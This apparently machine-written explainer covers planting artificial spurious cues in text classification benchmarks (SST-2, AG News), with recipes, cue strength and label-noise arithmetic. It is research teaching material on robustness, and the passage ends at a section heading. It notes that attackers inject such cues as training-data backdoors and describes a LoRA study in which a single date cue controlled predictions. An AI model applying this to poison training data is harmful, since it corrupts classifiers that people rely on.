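# Injecting artificial spurious cues into text classification benchmarks: how it is done and what it shows about robustness

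## What an injected cue is and why researchers plant one

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a sentence from a film review. It learns from labelled examples and can come to depend on any feature that helps predict the label in those examples, even one irrelevant to the task. To find out how far a classifier depends on irrelevant features, researchers add one to the text themselves and make it correlate with the label. This added feature is called an injected cue.

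SST-2, a much-used dataset of short film-review texts, contains the first of the two sentences below, a sample item in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). The second differs only in its last character. (The odd spacing is normal for this dataset.)

- it 's a charming and often affecting journey .
- it 's a charming and often affecting journey !

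Both sentences express the same opinion. Suppose a researcher edits the training data so that nine in ten negative texts end in an exclamation mark and nine in ten positive texts end in a full stop. A classifier that used only the last character would label 90% of the texts correctly while ignoring words such as "charming" and "affecting". It would also score 90% on test texts with the same edits, which seems like a good result. If the researcher swaps the marks in the test texts, the score drops to 10%, and the classifier labels the second sentence above as negative.

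The task signal is the content that is supposed to decide the label. In a dataset of reviews, this is the words that convey the reviewer's opinion, and in a dataset of news topics, it is the article's subject.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Many datasets contain natural shortcuts, which are irrelevant but predictive features that no experimenter added. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give the example of the name "Spielberg". Many of Steven Spielberg's films received good reviews, so his name appears mostly in favourable sentences, but unlike "wonderful", the name is not itself praise.

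Wang and Culotta trained a simple classifier that gives each word a positive or negative weight on sentences from film reviews. "Spielberg" and "animated" got large positive weights, as did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". "Seagal" (Steven Seagal, an actor known for martial-arts films) got a larger negative weight than "failure".

Relying on Spielberg's name doesn't hurt accuracy as long as the test sentences come from the same pool as the training sentences, because the name predicts the label there too. But it can cause errors when Spielberg makes a bad film. Wang and Culotta also describe a higher-stakes case in toxic comment detection. Terms for certain ethnic groups can correlate with the "toxic" label because those groups are often targets of harassment, and a classifier may then flag harmless comments that mention them.

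### What the experimenter gains by planting the cue

Someone has to decide whether a word such as "Spielberg" is irrelevant. Wang and Culotta had two human annotators mark a word as genuine if, all else being equal, they would expect it to help determine the label. The annotators agreed on about 96% of the words, which is high, but each label is still a judgement, and some words are ambiguous. For example, "animated" can name a type of film or praise a performance.

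Even a correct verdict doesn't show how much the word matters. The obvious way to check is to swap the word for another and see whether the correct label changes. Wang and Culotta considered a randomised trial of this kind infeasible across many words and sentences, so they searched the data for closely matching sentences instead. They paired "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin". Both are positive, which suggests that the name is not what makes the first one positive. The method works only where the data contain a good match. Wang and Culotta used such comparisons to build a second classifier that separates spurious words from genuine ones. It scored 0.776 on the film data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so its results are useful but far from certain.

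Planting a cue lets researchers run a controlled experiment, which natural data do not allow. They decide which sentences get exclamation marks, so they don't have to infer afterwards whether a sentence has one because of the opinion it expresses. They also set the cue strength, meaning how well the mark predicts the label, and can produce any test sentence with the mark, without it or with the wrong one. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) plant cues so that they can manipulate a feature's correlation with the label and then directly measure the harm from relying on that feature.

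The question is hard to answer on unaltered benchmarks, which lack that control. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, examined nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.) They trained simple classifiers on surface features of the questions, mainly single words and word pairs. On several benchmarks, these classifiers predicted the correct answers well above chance, although they could not do the reasoning the benchmarks were meant to test.

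Pacchiardi and colleagues tested whether language models used the same word patterns as the simple classifiers by comparing each model's score on questions the classifiers got right with its score on questions the classifiers got wrong. Some models did better on the first group, as one would expect if they relied on the patterns. But some showed little or no difference on benchmarks where the patterns predicted the answers well, and others showed a large difference where the patterns predicted poorly. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. These data alone probably could not have settled the matter, because a pattern spread over many ordinary words cannot be removed without rewriting the question, whereas an exclamation mark can simply be deleted.

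Researchers can control an injected cue, but it may be a poor substitute for a naturally occurring one such as "Spielberg". Attackers also inject cues into a model's training data, which lets them control its predictions on new text that contains the cue. Researchers inject cues to measure something, so they also need test texts in which the cue is absent or misleading.

### The two datasets: SST-2 and AG News

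SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the treebank to study how the parts of a sentence combine into its overall sentiment. The text comes from 10,662 Rotten Tomatoes review excerpts that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had collected. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, divided the excerpts into 11,855 sentences and 215,154 distinct phrases. Three annotators then rated every phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. Wang and Culotta's film data also come from Pang and Lee's collection, so the Spielberg shortcut very probably exists in SST-2 as well.

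For the two-class task, Socher and colleagues left out the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total. This left 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for validation (checks during development) and 1,821 for testing.

Many researchers encounter a different version of SST-2, which is one of nine language tasks collected in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Roughly nine in ten training items in this version must be phrases cut out of sentences, although *GLUE* describes it as using only sentence-level labels. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, lists 67,349 training items, almost ten times the number of non-neutral training sentences in the treebank. The validation and test sets still have 872 and 1,821 items. Training on phrases is common in any case. *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) describes one usual setting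 that trains on the 6,920 sentences and another that trains on 98,794 labelled phrases, both with full sentences for validation and testing.

Typical fragments are "fascinating and playful", labelled positive, and "tear your eyes away", labelled negative, which is hard to justify from those four words. An exclamation mark planted as a cue after "fascinating and playful" is one of four tokens (the units into which software splits a text, here words or punctuation marks). In the validation set, the same mark comes at the end of a whole sentence and is a much smaller part of the input. Many fragments also have no end punctuation, so an experimenter who adds marks without removing the existing ones may leave some texts with two marks and others with one.

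AG News is a topic dataset with four classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. It comes from a corpus of 496,835 articles from more than 2,000 news sources. According to *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), the academic news search engine ComeToMyHead gathered the articles. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) created the current version by taking the four largest categories and randomly drawing 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items from each, for totals of 120,000 and 7,600.

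Each AG News item consists of a headline and a short description. *A Multilingual Encoding Method for Text Classification and Dialect Identification* (2019) includes a sports item with the headline "Giddy Phelps Touches Gold for First Time" and a description of Michael Phelps's world-record swim in the 400 individual medley. Almost every content word in it relates to sport. An SST-2 fragment contains much less evidence for its label, which may depend on a single adjective. Random guessing scores 25% on AG News and about 50% on SST-2, so the same accuracy is further above chance on AG News.

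### From coloured digits to punctuation marks

The design that many of these experiments follow came from image recognition. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a training method of that name, IRM for short, which penalises features whose link to the label changes between training environments (portions of the training data collected or constructed under different conditions). To test it they needed a feature with exactly that property, so they made one. They took MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and turned it into Colored MNIST:

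1. Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour each image red or green according to its final label, but use the wrong colour for 20% of the images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test data.

The experiment depends on the second step. Once a quarter of the labels are wrong, a classifier that recognises every digit perfectly can score only 75%, while colour alone scores 80% in one training environment and 90% in the other. Standard training, which minimises the average error over the pooled training data (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), therefore tends to produce a classifier that depends on colour. In the test data, colour is right only 10% of the time.

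A year later, Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, adapted the method to SST-2 to create PunctuatedSST-2. They flipped a quarter of the labels, removed any punctuation at the end of each text, and added a full stop for positive or an exclamation mark for negative. The mark had the same error rates as colour in Colored MNIST. They chose an end mark because it leaves the sentence's meaning and grammar intact.

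They also set aside test texts in which the mark was as reliable as in training, so accuracy with a helpful cue can be compared to accuracy with a misleading one. With standard training, the classifier scored 71.2% and 81.8% on the held-out texts that matched the two training environments, but only 30.4% on texts with the cue reversed. The same kind of classifier scored 61.5% on that last set of texts when it was trained and tested without the added marks.

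A weak classifier would score near 50%, so a score of 30.4% means that something was pushing predictions toward the wrong class, and the mark was the only thing that had switched classes. The score is also well above the 10% that a classifier using only the mark would get, which suggests that the words still had some influence. The test sets were small (Choe and colleagues split 873 validation texts three ways), but the reversed score had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points over ten runs, far less than the drop.

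Other researchers soon adopted the dataset, and *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) uses it to test a modified form of IRM. Researchers still use the approach. In one of their 2026 experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted a token associated with a class before common function words such as "the" and "of", so that the cue recurs throughout the text. AG News was one of their three datasets. They too first corrupted 20% of the labels, to keep the task signal from dominating.

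### The models

Choe and colleagues used a small network with about 181,000 adjustable parameters. Its input for each text was the average of the word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of individual words, so it had no information about word order. The missing word order and the corrupted labels explain why even the version without added marks reached only about 61%.

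Most current classifiers start from a language model already trained on a large amount of general text. Fine-tuning continues that training on labelled examples of one task. A BERT-type encoder represents each word using the words on both sides of it, and a small added layer computes the label from the encoder's output. A GPT-type generator predicts each token from the tokens before it, so it can produce the label as a word, though researchers sometimes add a classification layer to it too.

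Grunenwald and colleagues froze the encoder, DistilBERT (a smaller relative of BERT), so that it turned each text into a fixed list of 768 numbers, and trained only a single layer on top. Any difference in results between two training methods therefore could not come from changes inside the encoder. However, the experiment covers only part of what happens in ordinary fine-tuning, where the encoder's parameters also change and a planted cue can alter the representation of the text itself.

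## Choosing the cue and where to put it

An experimenter can tie almost any feature of a text to its label. The table shows six kinds of cue applied to the SST-2 sentence about a charming journey, ordered from the smallest edit to the largest.

| Kind of cue | The sentence with the cue |
|---|---|
| Punctuation mark | it 's a charming and often affecting journey ! |
| Made-up token | zxq it 's a charming and often affecting journey . |
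| Suffix on a function word | it 's a charming andxxxxx often affecting journey . |
| Ordinary word | honestly , it 's a charming and often affecting journey . |
| Place name | i wrote this review in tokyo . it 's a charming and often affecting journey . |
| Rewritten style | 'tis a journey of much charm , and oft it stirs the heart . |

Small edits make for cleaner experiments because they change little else about the text, but large ones look more like the shortcuts in real data. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) object to small edits, saying that letters, marks or words attached to the start or end of a text are unrealistic, easy to detect and unlikely to affect large language models.

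Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model from a crude cue. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters fixed. In one test, they added a single date to the training texts of one class, and then to every test text. The model then assigned about 98% of the test texts to that class. They never added a date to the other class's training texts, so the cue was perfectly reliable during training, and a less reliable cue might have a weaker effect. They report the same pattern for their larger models.

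### A punctuation mark at the end of the text

A final punctuation mark is about the smallest edit possible, but it still needs some care.

People use exclamation marks for enthusiasm and sometimes for outrage, so "!" may already be evidence of sentiment. A pretrained language model has probably learned some such association. If it associates "!" with positive sentiment, the cue is easier to learn when tied to the positive label. When the cue is tied to the negative label, as in Choe and colleagues' PunctuatedSST-2, the model has to overcome the earlier association. An experimenter can try both pairings and compare the results, or choose more neutral marks, such as a comma and a full stop. On AG News the sentiment of "!" matters less, but the dataset has four classes, so the experimenter needs four different marks or can mark only some of the classes.

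The effect of a punctuation cue also depends on how the original text ends. Complete sentences in SST-2 mostly end in a full stop already, so putting a full stop on positive texts and an exclamation mark on negative ones hardly changes the positive sentences. The full stop then works more like the absence of a cue than like a cue. On a fragment with no end punctuation, both marks are new. Removing all final punctuation first, as Choe and colleagues did, makes the added mark equally new in both classes. However, it also deletes the occasional question mark or ellipsis that conveyed a reviewer's doubt, so a comparison model trained without the cue should get the same stripped texts.

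The space before a cue can also matter, depending on the tokenizer, the software that splits a text into tokens. BERT's tokenizer separates punctuation from words, so "journey!" and "journey !" produce the same tokens. The tokenizers of many GPT-type models treat a preceding space as part of the token, so "!" after a space and "!" directly after a letter are two different tokens, and "!!" may be a third. SST-2 has a space before each punctuation mark. An experimenter who adds marks without that space in training but with it in testing accidentally changes the cue for these models.

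If the cue is a punctuation mark, a cleaning step can delete it before the model receives the text. Many programs that turn texts into word counts discard punctuation by default. The classifier then shows no reliance on the cue, which is easy to mistake for robustness. Printing a few training examples after tokenization is enough to catch this.

### Made-up tokens and suffixes

A made-up string such as "zxq" has no sentiment and doesn't occur in the original data, so the experimenter controls every occurrence. But older models with a fixed vocabulary give all unknown words the same vector, which makes "zxq" indistinguishable from a rare surname, and newer tokenizers break it into shorter pieces that also occur inside real words. Because nobody would write "zxq" in a review, the results may also apply more to deliberate attacks than to accidents of data collection. Mateos Salles and colleagues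 used HTML tags, which are also unrelated to the task but are sometimes left in text collected from web pages.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, attached the made-up string to words that are already there. They chose function words, which hold a sentence together but say little about its content. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Take 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, and keep only the first twenty tokens of each.
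2. Label a review positive if it has four or five stars, and negative otherwise.
3. Toss a fair coin for each review. On one outcome, change "and" and "the" to "andxxxxx" and "thexxxxx". On the other, use the suffix "yyyyy" instead.
4. Resample the reviews until half are positive and the suffix has the intended relation to the label.

The main text of the paper lists the altered words as "the" and "a", but the appendix lists them as "and" and "the". In the final data, the coin toss matched the label in 30% of reviews, so 70% of those with "xxxxx" were negative. After this selection, 13,315 reviews remained for training and 3,699 for testing.

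Because a coin toss determines the suffix, it is unrelated to the review's content. The correlation comes entirely from which reviews the researchers kept. Swapping the suffixes turns any review into a counterpart that differs only in the cue. The suffix can also occur several times in one text, unlike a mark at the end of a text.

The drawback is that a text without function words can't carry the cue. On SST-2, "fascinating and playful" could take a suffix but "tear your eyes away" could not, and longer texts would tend to have more suffixes than shorter ones. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, reused the technique on Amazon and Yelp reviews. They kept only Amazon reviews with at least two uses of "the" and "and" in the first 30 words, and required at least one for Yelp, where the words are less common. All the remaining reviews can carry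 the cue, but the results apply to a narrower set of reviews.

Yu and colleagues also made a version based on a more realistic scenario. They mixed Amazon and Yelp reviews and inserted strings such as "amazon.xxx" and "yelp.yyy" at the function words. This imitates a dataset in which the source's name has leaked into the text and happens to correlate with one label.

### Ordinary words, names and styles

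Zhou and colleagues used the word "honestly" as the cue because it fits into a review without looking odd. They first removed every "honestly" from the data so that no text would carry the cue by chance. They then added the word to the start of a randomly chosen sentence, and did so more often in reviews with higher ratings.

An ordinary word is more realistic than "zxq", but it has a meaning of its own. Zhou and colleagues reasonably treat "honestly" as irrelevant to the rating, though people also use the word to introduce a complaint, and a pretrained model may have learned this association. In a variant, Zhou and colleagues drew the cue at random from fifteen expressions of similar meaning, including "to be honest" and "frankly speaking". Memorising one of these strings gives a classifier little help, so it has to learn all fifteen separately or respond to what they have in common.

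They took the same idea further with place names. Each review began with "I wrote this review in", followed by a country or a city, and the type of place depended on the rating. The training texts drew on 150 countries and 60 cities. The test texts used 46 other countries and 40 other cities, so a model could benefit from the cue only if it had learned the difference between a country and a city. (A few names, such as Singapore, are both.)

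Names of places and people resemble natural shortcuts such as "Spielberg", and they easily pass for real content. When Mateos Salles and colleagues tried to clean their altered data with grammar checkers and paraphrasing models, the programs often left the inserted names and numbers in place. But a name that is irrelevant to one task may be informative for another. Where a reviewer wrote a film review has no bearing on whether the review is favourable. In AG News, however, a country name is real evidence for the World class and "Phelps" for Sports, so neither would work there as an injected spurious cue.

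Style is the subtlest of these cues because it doesn't depend on any single word. Zhou and colleagues had the language model Llama2-70b rewrite reviews in a formal or casual register, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway. Such a shortcut could well arise naturally, since professional critics tend to write more formally than casual reviewers and often give lower ratings. A classifier could then learn to predict low ratings from formal language.

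Rewriting texts to add a cue gives up much of the control that makes planting one attractive. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the original beer review calls the mouthfeel "awful" and "dead flat". The casual version adds "flabby", "sticky" and "damn", while the Hemingway version drops "awful" and adds "a damn mess". These words express an opinion, so the edit changes the task signal along with the style, and any later drop in accuracy could come from either. Checking the rewritten texts can reduce this problem but takes extra work. Yu and colleagues decided against generative models for their tests partly because of cost and reproducibility, since every random seed and every cue strength would need a newly rewritten dataset.

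### Start, end or a random position

A cue at the start of a text is safe from truncation, because software usually cuts off the end of a text that exceeds the model's maximum length. An exclamation mark added at the end would disappear from the longest reviews. In a design like that of Veitch and colleagues, which cuts texts to twenty tokens, it would disappear from most reviews if the experimenter added it before the cut. Truncation is a minor concern for SST-2 because its items are short.

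The type of model may also matter. In a BERT-type encoder, position should make little difference in principle. A GPT-type generator processes text from left to right, so a cue at the start can affect the representation of everything that follows. A cue at the end can't do that, but it is at the position where an added classification layer normally takes its input.

Inserting the cue at a random position stops the model from relying on a fixed location, but it can also damage the text, for example by separating "not" from "good". Zhou and colleagues compromise by inserting the cue at the start of a random sentence, which keeps the grammar intact in a long review. Most SST-2 items are one sentence or less, so there the cue usually ends up at the start of the text.

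Mateos Salles and colleagues compared all three placements, with dates, countries and HTML tags as cues, and report that the cue controlled predictions wherever it was. This result may not extend to punctuation, because a comma, unlike a date in a film review, is conspicuous only where commas don't normally go.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, studied classifiers in which a selector picks out the words that matter and a predictor assigns the label from those words alone. The selected words are meant to explain the prediction. To test whether selectors pick irrelevant tokens, the researchers put a comma or a full stop before the first word of beer reviews. Positive reviews got a comma with a probability of 0.8 and a full stop otherwise; for negative reviews, the probabilities were reversed. Both marks are common in beer reviews, but not as the first character.

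The reviews rate separate aspects of a beer. Zhang and colleagues used aroma and palate but left out appearance, because reviewers often describe it in the first sentence, next to the added mark. They added marks to the training and validation data but not the test set.

One study compared six methods of selecting words, including a new one that favours words whose removal would change the prediction. In the aroma data, two of the older methods selected the added mark in more than 97% of cases. The new method selected it in 37.9%, slightly less than the next best at 40.3%. In the palate data, the rates ranged from 3.0% for the new method to 55.7%.

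Training with added marks changed accuracy on the untouched test reviews only slightly. For aroma, accuracy was 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points lower than for the same methods trained without the marks. For palate, the changes ranged from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.9. Each test set had only 200 reviews, so a single review changes accuracy by half a point, and many of these differences are within the variation between runs. A selector could pick the mark almost every time and lose little accuracy, because it could choose about a tenth of the tokens, or roughly nine in a review of average length, which left room for real evidence as well. The test reviews also had no added marks to mislead the classifier. The damage was clearer in the explanations, where one of the methods that nearly always picked the mark saw its score for agreement with the words chosen by human annotators fall from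 30.1 to 20.1 out of 100.

The selectors chose the mark less often for palate than for aroma, even though it was equally reliable in both datasets. This is odd because a mark that is right 80% of the time should be more useful for palate, where the words predict the label less well. Without added marks, the six methods reached 82% to 87% accuracy on aroma but only 74% to 77% on palate. Zhang and colleagues note the difference but don't explain it. How much the models used a cue depended on more than how well it predicted the label.

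### Availability and predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. An exclamation mark and a Shakespearean style could both match the label in 90% of training texts and so have the same predictivity, but the mark is probably far more available because the model has to recognise only one token.

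To study a feature's predictiveness and availability separately, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which each example was a list of 100 numbers with two hidden features mixed in. They set how often each feature agreed with the label. They varied availability by amplifying a feature so that it took up more of the input, or by passing it through extra layers of random transformations, which made it harder to recover. Amplifying a feature also represented repeating it.

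When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. In one setting, they relied more on a feature that was right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong in the input than on one that was right 90% of the time. This bias was larger in deeper networks and small in purely linear ones. An image classifier behaved similarly when one of two coloured shapes was larger.

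They also derived a formula for the trade-off in a simplified two-layer network. Let *a* be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of each class's average from zero on that feature, which increases with predictivity. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

*a*₁μ₁ > *a*₂μ₂.

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and 80% to about 0.84. By this formula, the 80% feature has more influence than the 90% feature once it is more than about 1.5 times as available. The derivation uses several approximations, so the exact ratio may not hold for real classifiers.

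Hermann and colleagues worked with number lists and images, but Yu and colleagues found a similar effect with suffixes added to text. Their classifiers used the cue more when there was more of it, even though it predicted the label no better. The researchers kept the cue's reliability in training at 90% and increased the amount injected fourfold and eightfold. They then tested two training methods on Amazon reviews in which the suffix matched its usual label only 10% of the time. With the normal amount of cue, the F1 score, a measure of classification performance that here runs from 0 to 100, was 56 for one method and 60 for the other. Both scores fell to about 42 at four times the amount and 33 at eight times. On test reviews where the suffix was as reliable as in training, the scores stayed close to 90.

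Text length similarly affects how available the cue is. In the word-averaging network that Choe and colleagues used, a final punctuation mark has five times as much weight in a four-token fragment as in a twenty-token sentence.

Availability is harder to quantify for text than for artificial data, because it depends partly on the model's pretraining and no agreed scale covers both a comma and a writing style. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that shortcut features themselves still have no unified formal definition. One rough measure of availability is how many training examples the model needs to learn to predict the cue itself reliably.

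The distinction between predictivity and availability also affects what an experiment can show. In PunctuatedSST-2, the flipped labels made the punctuation mark a better predictor than the words, so its availability may have played no part in the result. If a model relies on a mark that predicts the label less well than the words do, predictivity alone is a poor explanation.

### Which cue for which question

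Control matters more than realism when the goal is to compare training methods. A final mark or a suffix is a good choice because the experimenter can reverse it in any test text without changing the rest. A suffix can also be repeated, which raises the cue's availability without changing its strength.

Testing a tool that highlights influential words requires a cue with a known location. Zhang and colleagues knew which token was the added mark, so they could count how often a selector picked it. This count isn't possible with a Shakespearean style, which is spread throughout the sentence.

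An experiment that tests whether a model learns a general pattern or memorises a string should use a category as the cue, such as countries, with new members in the test set. An experiment on a particular natural shortcut should use a cue that resembles it, such as a source name for text merged from several websites, or a formal register for reviews by professional critics. These cues give the experimenter less control, and the edited texts take more effort to check.

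A small trial run is always worthwhile. Yu and colleagues say that planting a cue in text can take considerable effort because pretrained models are robust to many kinds of disturbance. If a model doesn't use the cue in the trial, a good result in the main experiment could mean either that the training method prevents shortcut learning or that the cue was too faint to learn. Repeating the main comparison with a second cue of the same strength but different availability also helps. If a training method works against "andxxxxx" but not against "honestly", the model may only have learned to ignore strange strings.

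## Setting how strongly the cue predicts the label

Once researchers have chosen a cue, they decide how many texts will contain it and how often it will point to the recorded label. Papers often summarise this in a single number, such as 0.9, but they don't all calculate it the same way, so a cue of 0.9 can be far more useful to a classifier in one design than in another.

### Strength, prevalence and the injection procedure

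Let *Y* be the label recorded in the training data and *C* the cue in a text, which can also be "none". The experimenter pairs each cue *c* with one label, *y*(*c*). Then

strength of *c* = P(*Y* = *y*(*c*) | *C* = *c*)

prevalence = P(*C* ≠ none).

Strength is the share of texts containing a given cue that have the label paired with it, and prevalence is the share of all texts that contain any cue. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024) use the same formula for strength in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, but call it "predictivity". With *N* equally common classes, a strength of 1/*N* means that the cue and the label are unrelated. A strength of 0.5 is therefore chance level on SST-2, which has two classes, but twice chance level on AG News, which has four.

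The labels usually exist before the cue does, so experimenters tend to work in the opposite direction and choose a cue for each label. Yu and colleagues, for example, gave 90% of negative texts one suffix and 90% of positive texts the other. This fixes the insertion rate, P(*C* | *Y*), which equals the strength only if the classes are balanced and have the same error rate. Suppose 80% of the reviews are positive and the experimenter applies the same 90% rule with punctuation marks. The mark for "positive" then has a strength of 0.97, and the mark for "negative" only 0.69.

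The procedure for punctuation marks is short:

```
for each (text, label) in the training data:
    with probability noise:
        label = a different label, chosen at random
    remove any punctuation from the end of text
    with probability prevalence:
        with probability match_rate:
            add the mark for label
        otherwise:
            add the mark for a different label, chosen at random
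```

This is the recipe that Choe and colleagues used for PunctuatedSST-2, with a setting for prevalence added. The last step of the recipe as they wrote it is reversed. It uses the matching mark with a probability of 0.2 or 0.1 in training, although they define the correlation elsewhere as one minus that probability. With two classes the error is harmless, because a mark that is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time. But on AG News, which has four classes, a mark that matched the label 20% of the time and otherwise belonged to a random other class would be almost uninformative.

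Because the procedure draws at random, the counts vary a little. With 10,000 texts and a match rate of 0.9, about 1,000 texts get the wrong cue, with a standard deviation of 30. If only a few dozen texts get a cue, the random variation is larger relative to the counts, and it is safer to fix the counts in advance.

### The same 0.9 in two designs

Take 10,000 SST-2 items, half of them positive. Every item gets one of two marks, and the match rate is 0.9.

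| Recorded label | Full stop | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4,500 | 500 |
| Negative | 500 | 4,500 |

A classifier that used only the mark would be right on 9,000 items, or 90%. Another way to measure the cue is in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Before looking at the mark, there is exactly one bit of uncertainty about the label. Afterwards, the remaining uncertainty is

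−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the mark provides about 0.53 bits.

Now suppose an experimenter adds the same mark to 90% of the Sports items in AG News and to 10% of the items in each other class.

| Recorded label | With the mark | Without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| World | 3,000 | 27,000 |
| Sports | 27,000 | 3,000 |
| Business | 3,000 | 27,000 |
| Sci/Tech | 3,000 | 27,000 |

A classifier that uses only the mark does best by labeling every marked item Sports, which is right 27,000 times. World, Business and Sci/Tech are equally likely for an unmarked item, so it can do no better than always pick one of them, which is right another 27,000 times. Its accuracy is therefore 54,000 out of 120,000, or 45%. The mark provides about 0.41 of the two bits needed to identify one of four equally likely classes.

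The "0.9" in this design is an insertion rate. By the formula above, the mark has a strength of 0.75, because 9,000 of the 36,000 marked items are not about sport, and a prevalence of 30%. With four marks, one for each class, and a match rate of 0.9, the cue alone would give 90% accuracy on AG News as well. It would provide about 1.37 bits of information about the label, more than three times as much as the single mark.

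Zhou and colleagues use "strength" in yet another way, to describe a factor λ that scales how often they insert the cue. In Yelp reviews with one to five stars, they inserted "honestly" at rates of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% respectively, each multiplied by a λ of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.6. But if the five ratings are equally common, 40% of the reviews that contain "honestly" have five stars at every λ. Lowering λ from 1.0 to 0.6 instead reduces the cue's prevalence from 50% to 30%. It also makes the absence of the word less informative, so the accuracy from the cue alone drops from 40% to 32%, compared with 20% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues found that models mostly relied on the cue less as λ fell, but that result is at least as much about prevalence as about strength.

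### Cues that occur in few texts

A cue can be harmful even at low prevalence. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) replaced actors' names in film reviews so that one name occurred with positive labels and another with negative ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 24,862 reviews and tested it on reviews containing the name associated with the opposite label.

When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a name and the cue's strength was 1.0, the wrong name lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 33 percentage points compared with the original names. When 1% contained a name, GPT-2 misclassified every test review that had the wrong name. GPT-2 learned that the name predicted the label perfectly in the reviews that contained one, even though the cue was of little use across the whole training set. At 1%, a classifier that used the name where there was one and guessed elsewhere would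 score 50.5%.

Eshuijs and colleagues also varied the strength, which they call purity, while keeping each name in 0.1% of the training reviews (about 25). At a strength of 0.8, about five of those 25 reviews had the opposite label, but the wrong name still lowered accuracy by four points. The accuracy a classifier could get from the cue alone is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a rare cue, and papers need to report strength and prevalence separately.

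The effect of prevalence may be less regular in other models. In a similar experiment with a frozen encoder, Grunenwald and colleagues measured drops under standard training of 19 points at 5% prevalence, 16 points at 10% and 29 points at 25%.

### Why some studies corrupt the labels

Suppose a model can label 94% of SST-2 sentences correctly from the words alone, and the experimenter adds a mark with a strength of 0.8. If errors from the words and the mark are independent, the words are right in about 80% of the cases where the two predict different labels. The mark can still help with ambiguous sentences, but a model that always followed it would lose accuracy even on the training data.

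Now suppose the experimenter flips 20% of the labels at random, and then adds marks that match the flipped labels 80% of the time. The words agree with the recorded label if the model reads the sentence correctly and nobody flipped the label, or if it misreads the sentence and the label was flipped too:

0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.764.

The mark now matches the recorded label 80% of the time, which makes it a better predictor than the wording. When the mark and the wording disagree, the mark matches the label about 55% of the time. Even a sentence with unmistakable wording has only an 80% chance of having the expected label, so the wording is never more reliable than the mark, and the best predictor on these training data follows the mark.

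In a two-class task where the words alone give an accuracy of *a* and the cue has a strength of *s*, the cue becomes the better predictor once the share of flipped labels exceeds (*a* − *s*)/(2*a* − 1), which is about 16% in the example above.

The order of the steps matters because flipping the labels after adding the marks also corrupts the cue. The mark would then agree with only 68% of the recorded labels, and the words would remain the better predictor.

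Whether an experiment needs label noise depends on the model. The word-averaging classifier that Choe and colleagues used is known to reach only about 80% accuracy on SST-2 with correct labels. The marks they added had an average strength of 0.85, so even with no labels flipped, the marks would have predicted the label better than the classifier could from the words. A fine-tuned language model classifies the sentences much more accurately, so label noise matters more.

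A cue can also reduce accuracy when it is the weaker predictor. Choe and colleagues tested this with coloured digits. Without label noise, and with colour strengths of 0.8 and 0.9, a model with standard training scored 92.7% on images with the colours reversed, compared with 97.9% when they trained and tested it on greyscale images. When they kept the 25% label noise but lowered the strengths to 0.55 and 0.65, the model scored 61.6% with reversed colours and 71.6% in greyscale. These losses are much smaller than in the usual design, where colour is the better predictor and accuracy on reversed colours falls well below 50%. Label noise had a similarly large effect in text. Grunenwald and colleagues found that flipping 20% of the AG News labels cut accuracy on reversed cues from 81% to 41% under standard training.

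Label noise makes the experiment less realistic, since few people would knowingly train a classifier on data in which every fifth label is wrong. A model that follows the cue in such data is using the best available predictor, so it is harder to call this a failure of the model than it would be with clean labels. Shortening the texts, as Yu and colleagues and others did by keeping only the beginning of each review, also weakens the task signal but leaves the recorded labels unchanged.

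### When the cue is always right

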